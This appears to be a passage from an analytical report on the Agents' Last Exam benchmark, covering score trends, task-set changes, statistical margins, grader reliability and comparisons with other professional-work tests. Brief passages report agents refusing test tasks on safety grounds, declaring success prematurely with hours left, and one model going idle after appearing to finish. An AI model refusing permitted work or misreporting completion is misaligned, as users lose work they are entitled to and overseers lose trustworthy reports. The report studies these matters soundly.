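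The same formula suggests that professions will cross the line at very different times. Code is quick to check because engineers can run automated tests, so $k$ is low, and agents became worth using while they still made many mistakes. Checking a set of audited accounts or a reading of a chest X-ray can take nearly as long as doing the work. If $k$ is 0.9, even an agent that passes 90% of the time saves nothing. Agents would then have to become reliable enough for employers to stop checking every result, and in medicine or auditing that decision also depends on regulators, insurers and courts.

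## How fast scores have risen since June 2026

The best full pass rate was 24.0% in June 2026 and 47.5% in November, but those figures come from different task sets, and new models account for only about 14 of the 23.5 points. Extending the trend gives a pass rate of 90% between December 2027 and September 2028, though the data are too limited to support any particular date in that range. An agent that passes 90% of its tasks would save an employer money even where checking the results takes half as long as doing the work.

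### The best scores by date

| Date | Best agent so far | Task set | Full pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | GPT-5.5 | v1 | 24.0% |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | v1 | 30.6% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | v1 | 32.2% |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | v1 | 34.2% |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | v1 | 38.2% |
| By October 23 | Kimi 3.1 Pro, tied with Opus 5.5 | v1.1 | 43.4% |
| By November 18 | Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 45.9% |
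| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | v1.1 | 47.5% |

The later pass rates come from Snorkel AI, which keeps an archived leaderboard for v1 (the June task set) and a current one for v1.1. The leaderboards don't date their entries, so most dates in the table are the models' launch dates. Berkeley RDI reported Sol's result within a week of the model's launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 is dated July 24, and Buntz (2026) covered Astra's test results in the trade magazine R&D World on September 3. Anthropic published the system card for Opus 5.5 later that month. GPT-5.5 was already available when the exam came out on June 9, so scores rose a little more slowly than the table suggests.

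In a short summary of the v1.1 results, GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 (46.9%) and Alibaba's Qwen 4 (46.7%). The full v1.1 leaderboard, which has Gemini 4 Carbon on top, appears slightly older, since it lists none of those three models.

Google reported a pass rate of 39.5% for Gemini 4 Argon in mid-October, according to the model-tracking site LLM Reference, which doesn't specify the task set. The score is probably from v1, because 60 of v1's 152 tasks rounds to 39.5% and no whole number out of 122 does. If so, Gemini 4 Argon passed two more tasks than Opus 5.5.

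### Scores that rose without a new model

Some of the rise in v1 scores came from retesting the same models. GPT-5.5 in Codex rose from 24.0% in the June results to 26.6% on the archived leaderboard, and Fable 5 rose from 22.0% to 25.7%. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code rose the most, from 15.8% to 27.0%, which would have put it first in June.

Snorkel AI doesn't explain these changes, but it warns that Anthropic may have served a less capable variant of Fable 5 during testing, so the scores may understate the model's ability. Fable 5 also declined some test questions because of Anthropic's safety policies, but refusals probably weren't the main problem. It passed 22.8% of the ALE tasks it answered itself, less than a point above its overall rate, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. For Opus 4.8, the 11-point jump suggests a problem with the original runs,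 such as a timeout or a setting in the harness.

In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol led Fable 5 by 13.1 points in mean score, but the lead is only 4.9 points in the new figures on the archived leaderboard. Fable 5's score rose between OpenAI's two launch tables because the 48.7% in the September table is the mean score from that leaderboard.

They also raise the starting point of the trend. If the best agent available in June could pass 27.0% of the tasks, new models added 11.2 points on v1 by September rather than 14.2.

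### Progress by tier

The table shows where agents improved on the June task set. It compares the best pass rate in each tier in June with Opus 5.5's pass rate, which is the highest in all three tiers on the archived leaderboard.

| Tier | Best in June | Opus 5.5 | Extra tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term (67 tasks) | 38.1% | 53.7% | about 10 |
| Full-Spectrum (55 tasks) | 23.6% | 32.7% | 5 |
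| Last-Exam (38 tasks) | 2.6% | 15.8% | 5 |

The Full-Spectrum tier had the smallest gain in percentage points. It matters most for forecasts about professional work as a whole because it covers every occupation group. However, five tasks are not many to judge from, and a score of 32.7% on 55 tasks has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points either way.

Opus 5.5 also collected much more partial credit. Its mean score was 83.9% in Near-Term, 58.4% in Full-Spectrum and 33.9% in Last-Exam.

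### June's best score at a fifteenth of the price

The cost of matching June's best agents fell much faster than the best score rose. GPT-6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, passed 25.0% of the v1 tasks for an estimated $21. In June, GPT-5.5 in the ALE-Claw harness passed 23.0% for $326. The total cost fell about 15-fold in less than five months, and the cost per passed task fell from about $9 to 55 cents. Luna was slower, with a total running time of 132 hours compared with 51 for GPT-5.5.

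Opus 5.5, which has the best score, cost $1,340 to run on the whole set, or about $23 for each task it passed. An employer who wants the most reliable agent still pays a price similar to June's. One who accepts a 25% pass rate now pays almost nothing for the agent, and the main expense is paying someone to check its work.

### The change from v1 to v1.1

The public set of Agents' Last Exam (ALE) shrank from about 150 tasks to 122 in October. On October 19, LLM Reference found results on the old official leaderboard. On October 23, it found the first v1.1 score, which was in a launch table from the Chinese company Moonshot.

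Six pairings of model and harness have scores on both sets and don't differ in any obvious way that would rule out a comparison:

| Model and harness | v1 pass rate | v1.1 pass rate | Change | v1 mean | v1.1 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 34.2 | 42.6 | +8.4 | 59.3 | 73.1 |
| Kimi K3, Kimi Code | 28.3 | 35.2 | +6.9 | 51.6 | 63.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 38.2 | 43.4 | +5.2 | 63.2 | 71.6 |
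| MiniMax M3.1 Flash, Codex | 27.0 | 29.5 | +2.5 | 52.9 | 58.9 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash, Claude Code | 29.6 | 29.5 | −0.1 | 55.0 | 57.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 30.6 | 30.3 | −0.3 | 53.6 | 48.4 |

The first three pairings gained 6.8 points on average. For each, both leaderboards list the same effort setting, which controls how long a model reasons before it acts, or neither lists one. The settings for the other three seem to have changed, which makes their results harder to interpret. A seventh pairing, GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex, fell from 30.3% to 5.7%, but its v1.1 run had the effort setting turned off.

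Snorkel AI gives the new number of tasks but doesn't list what changed or explain why. Astra's pass rate was 34.2% on 152 tasks and 42.6% on 122, which works out to 52 passes on each set. Kimi K3 also passed the same number on both, 43. These results would be expected if the exam's makers had mostly removed tasks that these agents couldn't pass.

Deleting tasks can't be the whole explanation. Multiplying each agent's mean score by the number of tasks gives its total credit, which fell from about 90 points to 89 for Astra and from about 81 to 59 for Sol. If the makers had only deleted 30 tasks and kept the old results for the rest, Astra would have averaged about 3% on the deleted tasks and Sol, the weaker model, about 75%, which isn't believable. At least some of the v1.1 scores must come from new runs, repaired tasks or different settings.

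The reasons for removing tasks affect what the higher scores mean. Terminal-Bench 4.0 lists its reasons for removing eight tasks: every recent model solved two, models refused two, two had public solutions, and two had quality or compatibility problems. It also fixed 19 others. Removing tasks that every model solves lowers scores, while removing broken ones raises them. If the tasks removed from ALE were sound but very hard, v1.1 is just an easier test. If they were broken, v1 understated what agents could do, and v1.1 is the better measure.

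Either way, 24.0% and 47.5% aren't comparable. Taking 6.8 points off the November score to put it on the v1 scale gives about 40.7%. The headline rise then splits into three parts:

$$23.5 = \underbrace{3.0}_{\text{retesting June's models}} + \underbrace{6.8}_{\text{new task set}} + \underbrace{13.7}_{\text{new models}}$$

The split is approximate because 6.8 is an average of gains ranging from 5.2 to 8.4. Averaging all six pairings in the table would lower that figure to 3.8 and leave about 17 points attributable to new models.

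A chart on the v1.1 page could mislead readers in the other direction because it still uses figures from the June task set. It shows Codex's best result as 25%, but the leaderboard above it lists Codex with GPT-6 Astra at 42.6%.

### Pass rates and mean scores in company announcements

AI companies often publish the mean score instead of the pass rate. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives two mean scores for Sol, 53.6 in the text and 52.7% in the table, probably from different effort settings or runs. The table labels its figure only "Agents' Last Exam", so a reader could easily think Sol completed more than half of the tasks.

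The archived leaderboard confirms that the 59.3% in OpenAI's launch table for Astra is also a mean score.

Google switched from reporting pass rates to reporting an averaged score. *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, Google DeepMind's model card for a small model, gives a pass rate of 26.3%, and the 39.5% Google reported for Gemini 4 Argon was also a pass rate. In November, Google reported 75.8% on v1.1, which LLM Reference describes as an averaged score that Google computed itself, using its own Antigravity harness. That score is almost certainly for Gemini 4 Carbon, which has a mean of 77.4% and a pass rate of 45.9% on the v1.1 leaderboard. Google's three numbers rise from 26% to 40% to 76%, but most of the last increase comes from the change of measure.

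Comparing pass rates with mean scores has already produced a false trend. LLM Reference's page shows ALE scores rising by 32.6 points between October 23 and November 18, which is exactly the gap between Moonshot's pass rate of 43.2% for Kimi 3.1 Pro and Google's mean score of 75.8%. On the v1.1 leaderboard, the best pass rate rose by 2.5 points between those two models. The page warns that some of its rows aren't comparable, but its trend figure doesn't account for this.

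Such breaks are common. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) examined 57 documents that seven AI companies published about their flagship models. In a typical document, only about a third of the agent results used the same benchmark, version, subset and harness that the company had used for its previous flagship. Forecasters who rely on launch announcements will therefore struggle to build a consistent series of scores for almost any agent benchmark.

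### How precise the scores are

The 122 tasks are a small sample of the professional work they stand for. For a pass rate $p$ on $n$ tasks, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Gemini 4 Carbon's score of 45.9% on 122 tasks has a margin of error of 8.8 points, which gives a range of roughly 37% to 55%. This margin is calculated as if the tasks were a random sample, which they aren't, so the uncertainty about professional work in general is larger. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* shows such a range next to each score on a much smaller benchmark of 30 programming tasks, where GPT-6 Astra's 28.0% has a range of 13.3% to 42.0%. ALE's leaderboards would be easier to read if they also showed these ranges.

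Comparing two agents on the same tasks calls for a different calculation. Tasks that both pass or both fail say nothing about which agent is better, so only the tasks on which they differ count. Suppose one agent passes five more tasks than another. The clearest possible case is that it passed five the other failed, and the other passed none that it failed. If the agents were equally good and each such task were a coin toss, a five-to-nil result in either direction would still occur

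$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 \approx 6\%$$

of the time. By the usual 5% standard, a lead of five tasks can never be enough.

GPT-6.2 Astra passed 58 tasks, or 47.5%. Its lead over any agent that passed at least 53 is not statistically significant. Those agents include Fable 5.2, Qwen 4, Gemini 4 Carbon, Kimi 3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5, so six models from five companies are effectively tied for first place. GPT-6 Astra passed 52 tasks, and its gap from GPT-6.2 Astra would be significant only if it passed no task that GPT-6.2 Astra failed.

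Other agent benchmarks have the same problem. Dong and colleagues analyzed the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and OSWorld-Verified, a test of general computer use, and found no pair of neighbors on any of the three that differed significantly. (They also discuss a coding benchmark called ALE-Bench, which is unrelated to Agents' Last Exam.)

By contrast, the luck of which tasks were in the exam can't explain the rise on v1 between June and September. Opus 5.5 passed about 21 more tasks than GPT-5.5 did in June, and that difference would be statistically significant even if the two had passed no tasks in common. The retesting described above does explain part of the rise.

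Grading errors are harder to allow for. Dong and colleagues report that, for the typical leading agent on SWE-bench Verified, stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the solutions that had passed. They also cite an audit of OSWorld in which about one in six failed runs should have passed. If the same share of failed runs on ALE should have passed, GPT-6.2 Astra's true pass rate would be about 56% instead of 47.5%. ALE's error rate may be lower because its experts check each task's grader before release.

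The record is also slightly too high because it is always the best score of many, and the best score tends to be a lucky one. If ten agents are equally good and chance moves each one's score by about 2 points from run to run, the highest score will average about 3 points above their true level. The archived leaderboard has 45 entries, far more than the June one, so there have been more chances for a lucky score to raise the record.

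### Extending the trend to 90%

Scores on a benchmark can't rise above 100%, so forecasters often fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bt)}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the pass rate $t$ months after June 9, 2026. The number $a$ sets where the curve starts, and $b$ sets how fast the odds of passing grow. A least-squares fit to the log-odds of the five v1 records, with Opus 5.5 placed in mid-September, gives $a = -1.07$ and $b = 0.178$. The odds of passing then double about every four months. At a pass rate of 90% the odds are nine to one, so the curve gets there after

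$$t = \frac{\ln 9 + 1.07}{0.178} \approx 18.4 \text{ months},$$

in December 2027. Different choices about the data move the date:

| Scores used for the fit | 90% reached in |
|---|---|
| The five v1 records | December 2027 |
| The same, plus Google's 39.5% for Gemini 4 Argon | February 2028 |
| The same five, with June's best score corrected to 27.0% | May 2028 |
| The five v1 records plus 47.5% from v1.1, unadjusted | December 2027 |
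| The same, with 47.5% lowered to 40.7% for the new task set | May 2028 |
| Both corrections | September 2028 |

The last row is probably the fairest measure, because it removes both known sources of false progress. In that row, the best pass rate rose by about 2.6 points a month between June and November, but reaching 90% by the end of 2027 would have required three to four points a month. Agents have therefore been somewhat behind the pace Amodei's forecast requires, if 90% is the right standard for it. Without the corrections they seem to be roughly on pace, so the conclusion depends on two uncertain adjustments.

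The date is less certain than it looks in the table. All six rows use nearly the same scores, and small changes to those scores or their dates can move the result by months. Placing Opus 5.5 at the end of September instead of the middle moves the first date from December 2027 to February 2028. A curve through only the first and last v1 records reaches 90% in October 2027. If the June score were three points higher and the September score three points lower, the date would be August 2028, and with the opposite changes it would be May 2027. Three points is less than half the margin of error on either score.

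The v1.1 scores are even less useful on their own. Opus 5.5, which came out in September, and Kimi 3.1 Pro, whose result appeared on October 23, tied at 43.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra now has the best score, 47.5%. A curve from Kimi's result to Astra in mid-November reaches 90% in October 2027, but starting it in mid-September, with Opus, moves the date to April 2029. Both dates depend on a gain of five tasks, which could be chance, and if there was no real gain, the curve never reaches 90%.

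Even with more scores of the same kind, the shape of the curve would remain uncertain, because agents have so far covered only its lower half, where a logistic curve looks much like a straight line. A straight line through the v1 records reaches 90% in November 2027, and the logistic curve reaches it in December. The gap is wider at 99%, which the straight line reaches in January 2028 and the logistic curve in February 2029. The data so far can't show which date is right, and the difference would matter to an employer in a field where rare errors are very expensive.

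The curve also depends on agents eventually being able to pass every task. If more than a tenth of the tasks have faulty graders or need something the agent can't get, no agent will score 90%, however capable it is. If AI speeds up AI research as much as people who forecast early automation expect, scores will start to rise faster, and dates extrapolated from the 2026 trend will be too late. Progress will slow if companies used up the easiest gains when they began training for this kind of work.

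A better test will be possible in June 2027, when the steepest fit to the v1 records predicts a best pass rate of about 74% and the fit with both corrections predicts about 61%. A 13-point gap should be detectable with 152 tasks, since the margin on each score is 7 or 8 points, and less when agents take the same tasks. But somebody would have to keep running the June 2026 tasks. Berkeley RDI plans to expand the full pool from 1,500 tasks to 5,000 by the end of 2026. If an agent took all 5,000, the margin on a score of 45.9% would shrink from 8.8 points to 1.4. Each six-monthly replacement of the public set would also break the series again, unless the team tests at least a few of the same agents, with the same settings, on both the old and new tasks.

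## Whether near-zero scores mean agents are far from doing the hardest work

In June, agents passed almost none of the 38 tasks in Last-Exam, ALE's hardest tier. By September, the best agent had passed six. The June scores were good evidence that agents couldn't yet complete this work reliably, but a poor guide to how long that would last. The ALE team seems to have picked the tasks partly because agents failed them, and the share of tasks an agent passes in full can stay near zero even while the agent improves a great deal.

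### How tasks reached the hardest tier

Sun and colleagues describe Last-Exam as "the hardest workflows, on which most agents achieve a 0% pass rate", and give no other rule for choosing its tasks. They similarly describe Near-Term as work that agents could partly complete. Only Full-Spectrum has a rule that doesn't depend on agents' results. They write that Last-Exam is meant to give the exam "long-term headroom", meaning room for scores to rise.

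The tier's contents also suggest that tasks were assigned to it based on agents' results. It includes taking a processor design through to final layout checks and calculating how silicon absorbs light, which few people could do. But it also includes parsing a company's annual report into a fixed set of financial tables, which many accountants would find routine.

If tasks were put in the hardest tier because agents failed them, that selection partly explains the near-zero scores. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of passing each of 100 tasks. It will fail about 80 on its first run. If somebody then labels those 80 the hardest tier, the agent's score on that tier is 0%, even though it would pass about 16 of them on a second attempt.

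But luck of this kind doesn't explain much of the June result, because the tasks really were beyond Codex with GPT-5.5. The tier already existed when the leaderboard opened on June 9, and the team later reran that agent until it had three runs of the public tasks. Its pass rate on Last-Exam is still 0.0%. The two extra runs of 38 tasks added 76 attempts, and an agent with an average chance of just 5% per task would have passed at least one of them about 98% of the time.

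The selection matters more when people draw conclusions about work in general. The team could have made the tier larger or smaller, and its score would still have been close to zero. So the score doesn't show what share of professional work agents can't do, or that the hardest tasks for agents are also the hardest for people.

### How reliability turns into full passes

An agent gets a full pass only if everything the grader checks is right. If a task has $n$ independent requirements and the agent meets each with probability $r$, the chance of a full pass is

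$$P(\text{pass}) = r^n.$$

| Reliability on each part | Passes on ten-part tasks | Passes on thirty-part tasks | Expected passes on 38 thirty-part tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 25% | 1.5% | 0.6 |
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 8 |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 28 |

An agent that gets 87% of the parts right would more likely than not pass none of 38 thirty-part tasks, and so would a far less capable agent that gets 50% right. If the first agent improved to 95%, its expected number of passes would rise from less than one to eight. A forecaster who watched only the pass rate would see little progress for a long time and then a sudden jump.

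The jump is this steep only if errors are independent. In practice they probably cluster, because an agent that misunderstands a mold simulation will get most of the numbers wrong. If so, an agent with the same average reliability passes more tasks outright, since its errors are concentrated in fewer tasks, and its pass rate rises more gradually as it improves.

### Whether the failures were near misses

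An agent that is almost good enough can still have a near-zero pass rate, but the mean scores suggest that June's agents weren't close. If graders gave equal credit for each part of a task, an agent that got 87% of the parts right would have a mean score of about 87%. On Last-Exam, Codex with GPT-5.5 had a mean score of 11.2%, and the best agent had 12.8%.

These averages limit how many near misses there could have been. If a score of at least 0.8 counts as a near miss, the largest possible share of them is

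$$\frac{0.112}{0.8} = 14\%,$$

or about five of the 38 tasks, and only if Codex scored nothing on all the others.

Gates make near-zero scores harder to interpret, because a failed gate turns a partly correct deliverable into a zero. Sun and colleagues estimate that most of the released graders have at least two points where they can stop early and return zero. Some of these gates check only that a file exists.

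Two gates wouldn't be enough to explain an 11% average, though. Suppose an agent passes each gate 87% of the time and then earns 87% of the remaining credit. With two gates, its mean score is

$$0.87^2 \times 0.87 \approx 66\%.$$

It would take about 15 such gates to bring the mean down to 11%. Gates could explain the low scores only if agents were much worse at passing them than at the rest of the task. That is possible for some tasks. For example, the collision check on a cutting path is a single gate, but a collision in any one of thousands of movements fails it.

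Partial credit can also make an agent look closer to success than it is. In the Snorkel AI talk, Sun gave the example of a grader that awards some credit for downloading the right file, even if every later step fails. Opus 4.7 scored 0.476 on the mold simulation, which is also in the Last-Exam tier, and some of the numbers it submitted were estimates.

Most of June's failures on this tier were probably substantial, though an unknown number of the zeros may have gone to nearly finished deliverables. A count of how many runs failed at each gate would mostly answer the question, but Sun and colleagues publish only the final score for each task.

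### Passes since June

Claude Opus 5.5's six passes in September are the most direct evidence against reading the June zeros as a sign of great distance. Its mean score on the tier was 33.9%, about three times Codex's in June. With the six passes taken out, its average on the other 32 tasks was

$$\frac{33.9 - 15.8}{100 - 15.8} \approx 21\%.$$

The agent had therefore finished some of the hardest tasks while still doing badly on most of the rest. This suggests that agents are learning particular kinds of work one after another. If an agent were equally reliable everywhere, a 15.8% pass rate on thirty-part tasks would imply 94% reliability on each part, and the mean score would be far higher than 33.9%.

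If that is right, agents in June were about three months from succeeding at some of the tier's tasks, and may be years from succeeding at others. In Sun and colleagues' chart of June scores, the tasks near the bottom include simulating how crystals vibrate and turning 2D drawings into a 3D model of a building. A forecaster who cares about architects would learn more from the building task than from the tier's average.

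### The missing human pass rate

Nobody has reported how often people pass these tasks, so the gap between agents and people is unknown. The best agent's 15.8% would be less than a fifth of the experts' pass rate if experts passed 90% of the tier, but just over half of it if they passed 30%.

Strict grading can fail competent people as well as agents. In the chest X-ray task, full credit requires the right choice between two readers' proposals in all nine cases. A radiologist who agreed with the reference answer 90% of the time, independently in each case, would get all nine right only

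$$0.9^9 \approx 39\%$$

of the time. Specialists do disagree about such images, and the task exists because two readers had marked them differently. A number from a deterministic simulation leaves much less room for disagreement, so the human pass rate probably varies a lot between tasks.

A human baseline would be expensive. If two experts each spent three days on each of the 38 tasks, the team would have to pay for 228 days of specialist work. Even a baseline for ten tasks would help, especially if it included some that look routine, such as the annual report.

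### The effect of the five-hour limit

Running out of time explains few of the failures on the hardest tier. Agents had five hours to reproduce projects that had taken experts days or weeks, but only 6.4% of runs on that tier reached the limit. If all of those runs had passed with more time, the average pass rate would have risen by at most 6.4 percentage points.

The runs that hit the limit probably wouldn't have passed without it. Their mean score was 1.3%, compared with 7.0% for the other runs on the tier. Some agents may have had good work in progress that they hadn't yet saved to the output folder, but there is little sign that many were close to finishing.

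More often, agents stopped too soon. ALE-Claw with GPT-5.5 averaged 28 minutes on each Last-Exam task, so it usually gave up or declared success with more than four hours left. The 6.4% wouldn't include runs in which agents chose quick approximations because they expected to run out of time, but an agent worried about the deadline would presumably have used more than a tenth of the time available.

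Later agents didn't gain much from being told to work longer. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) removed the time limits from 222 tasks, 12 of them from ALE, and asked three agents to work on each task for three different lengths of time. The longest was typically 16 times the shortest. Scores were the same at the shortest and longest lengths on nearly two-thirds of tasks, and higher at the longest on only 23% to 25%.

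Agents often ignored the request to work longer, which weakens the test. Fable 5.1 worked only 1.9 times longer when asked to work 16 times longer. GPT-6 Astra provides a better test because it worked about 12 times longer, but its score rose on just 23% of tasks. Astra didn't always spend the extra time working. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify, the agent went to sleep after it appeared to have finished.

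Extra time raised scores a lot on a few tasks. On one task from OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Fable 5.1 scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

The experiment can't rule out a similar effect on ALE's hardest work. About a quarter of the 222 tasks were exam questions, and an agent that answers a question correctly in one minute can't improve its score by working for 20. The requests for ALE tasks also went no higher than two and a half hours. Still, the results and the low timeout rate suggest that raising ALE's limit from five hours to fifty would have changed the June scores very little unless agents first got better at noticing that their work was unfinished.

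### Whether the graders are reliable

A faulty grader can also produce a zero, and this matters most in the hardest tier. Suppose that 5% of the roughly 150 public tasks, or seven or eight tasks, have graders that reject every correct answer. No agent would pass them, so a team that sorted tasks by agents' failures could put nearly all of them in Last-Exam, where they would make up about a fifth of the tier. The error rate could therefore be low across the exam but high in the tier that people cite as the frontier.

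Small errors in individual checks compound, as an agent's errors do. If work must pass 30 independent checks and each wrongly rejects correct work 5% of the time, a perfect deliverable passes only 21% of the time.

Nobody appears to have published an independent audit of ALE's graders. The closest is a study of similar ones by researchers at Scale AI, a company that sells AI training data. Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Graders?*, name ALE as a benchmark that uses programmed checks, but they examined OSWorld 2.0 and 38 office tasks from their own training set. (These are unrelated to ALE's 38 hardest tasks.)

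Some graders were too strict. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent has to find an approval letter among decoys and compile a checklist across ten files, but the grader scores all of this work with a single comparison to a reference file. A leading model scored 0 on the task, while two weaker models scored 1. In another task, an agent that schedules a meeting correctly but formats it slightly differently can score zero, the same as an agent that never attempted the task.

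Shi and colleagues also found graders that were too lenient. They took correct deliverables for their 38 tasks and corrupted the most important number in each. None of the 38 graders failed the corrupted document, and 25 still gave it full marks. AI models had written these graders, and every grader had passed the usual check of giving the reference answer a perfect score.

The study partly supports ALE's design. Shi and colleagues recommend strict gates for the most important facts and finer scores for everything else, which is close to the gate-and-score method. They also gave an AI judge three identical copies of one output and got three different scores, which supports the Berkeley team's preference for grading with code. But their corruption test shows that checking a grader against the reference answer isn't enough, and Sun and colleagues don't report running a similar test.

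An agent can score 0 on an ALE task even if it is able to do the work. Most graders first check that the reference files are in place and return 0 if any are missing. This prevents a broken setup from giving an agent credit it hasn't earned, but it also means that an agent can fail because of a fault in the exam. Sun and colleagues don't report how often this happened. An agent also gets a 0 if it refuses a task for safety reasons.

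Sun and colleagues describe a careful review of each task before it enters the exam, but they give no error rate for the graders. To measure one, outsiders need the team's approval to see the reference answers. Other benchmark makers have published more about their graders' accuracy. Mercor (2026), for instance, measured how often its AI judge caught answers that hedge between several possibilities, and compared the judge with independent human evaluators.

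The team may have removed some faulty tasks when it cut about 30 for v1.1 in October, but the v1.1 leaderboard doesn't explain the cut. Snorkel AI lists the annual report and a circuit board layout among its v1.1 examples, so at least two Last-Exam tasks remain. The v1.1 leaderboard doesn't give separate scores for the hardest tier, so its higher pass rates don't show whether agents have passed more of that tier's tasks since September.

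## Whether passing the tasks would mean doing the job

Passing ALE's tasks would show that an agent can finish well-specified computer projects. A job also includes deciding which projects to do and working out what other people want. Sun and colleagues nevertheless treat a pass as a sign that an agent is ready to work in the profession. Other tests of professional work give reason to doubt this, because they set different standards for acceptable work and often give the same model very different scores.

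### Four other tests of professional work

OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025 to measure how well models produce what it called "authentic work deliverables", such as legal briefs, engineering blueprints and nursing care plans (Axios, *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work*, 2025). The test has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations, from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. Experts devised the tasks, which take a professional seven hours on average. Experts also grade each model by comparing its output with a professional's and picking the better one or calling it a tie. According to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, the best result as of February 2026 was 74%, from GPT-5.2 Pro, whose work won 60% of the comparisons and tied in 14%. Much stronger models have come out since, so a current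 score would probably be higher.

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, makes a similar comparison using real freelance projects. Freelancers supplied 240 projects they had already completed for clients, in fields such as 3D modeling, architecture and video. The projects took 29 hours on average and were worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder. Human evaluators decide whether the agent's deliverable is at least as good as the freelancer's, and the automation rate is the share of projects where it is.

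The best automation rate on RLI rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026, when the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported results for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder and Import AI (2026) give 16.1%, but 38 of 240 projects is 15.8%, and no whole number of projects out of 240 gives 16.1%. Some of the rise came from a better setup. The first agents had one hour per project, while those tested in July had up to 24 hours and a second agent that criticized each draft.

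Surge AI, a company that sells AI training data, built DAYJOB: Tax from 50 professional tax assignments with 1,789 files. The assignments cover areas including individual returns, partnerships, estates and international taxation. The agent has to search the client's records and find issues that the client may have overlooked. An attempt passes only if it scores at least 95% on the grading rubric. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of its attempts. Agents did much better on Surge's related healthcare and finance tests. Claude Opus 5.5 led both, with 48.3% in healthcare and 42.5% in finance, compared with 9.2% in tax.

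Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. The first round, in October, had 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research and research design (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received roughly what a new employee would get, including a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt per task without human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting an average of 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its staff.

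In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Hong reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor on the data center analysis. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%. That same month, OpenAI advertised "Professional outputs that match industry standards" on its launch page, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

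No agent passed any of Epoch's tasks, partly because of how Epoch chose them. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that they removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If a test drops every task that agents master, agents will keep scoring zero on it even as staff hand over more of their work.

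| Test | What counts as success | Best result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts prefer the output to a professional's, or call it a tie | 74% | February 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | Evaluators rate the deliverable at least as good as a freelancer's | 15.8% | July 2026 |
| DAYJOB: Tax | The work reaches 95% on a rubric | 10.8% | Fall 2026 |
| Epoch's staff tasks | The work meets every requirement for an employee | No tasks passed | November 2026 |
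| ALE v1.1 | The output earns full credit from the task's grader | 47.5% | November 2026 |

### Why the results differ so much

Differences between models explain only part of the spread in scores. GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on RLI, although in both tests people judge whether the model's work is at least as good as a professional's. The choice of tasks must account for much of that gap.

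Agents probably do worse on RLI than on GDPval more because of the type of output than because of the length of the projects. GDPval's outputs are mostly documents and spreadsheets, while RLI's are 3D models, animations and other work that someone can evaluate by looking or listening. RLI's early harnesses were also poorly suited to such work because their Linux machines couldn't run programs like Photoshop. RLI projects take people about four times as long as GDPval tasks, but when the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken a freelancer, it found that agents did no worse on the longer ones.

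The RLI finding on length is also a problem for forecasts that extend METR's time horizons to all office work, because they assume that tasks that take people longer are harder for agents. That holds fairly well in software, but on RLI agents took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours, and couldn't transcribe music that a skilled person can transcribe quickly.

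Models also rank differently on different tests. GPT-5.5 narrowly beat Fable 5 on ALE in June, but on RLI it scored 6.3% to Fable 5's 15.8%. The RLI comparison slightly favors Fable 5, which had a budget of $150 per project rather than $50 because it costs more to run.

GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% on GDPval and ALE's 47.5% are also on different scales. GDPval compares a model's work with one professional's, so a model doesn't need 100% to match people. If two equally good professionals competed and tied 14% of the time, each would win 43% of the time and win or tie 57% of the time. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% is well above that. On ALE, the expert's own answer earns full credit by construction, and nobody knows what a second expert would score. Brand and Burnham also point out that little is known about how GDPval's experts make their comparisons, so a polished document might win despite a mistake that would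 matter to a client.

A less careful grader can give the same work a much higher score. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for RLI and tuned it until its acceptance rate for four older models matched the human rate of about 3%. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator. Its 3D model was crude and untextured, but a judge had to open the 3D file to see that. A grading program like most of ALE's would also miss this problem unless someone had written a check for it.

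### Pass marks and partial credit

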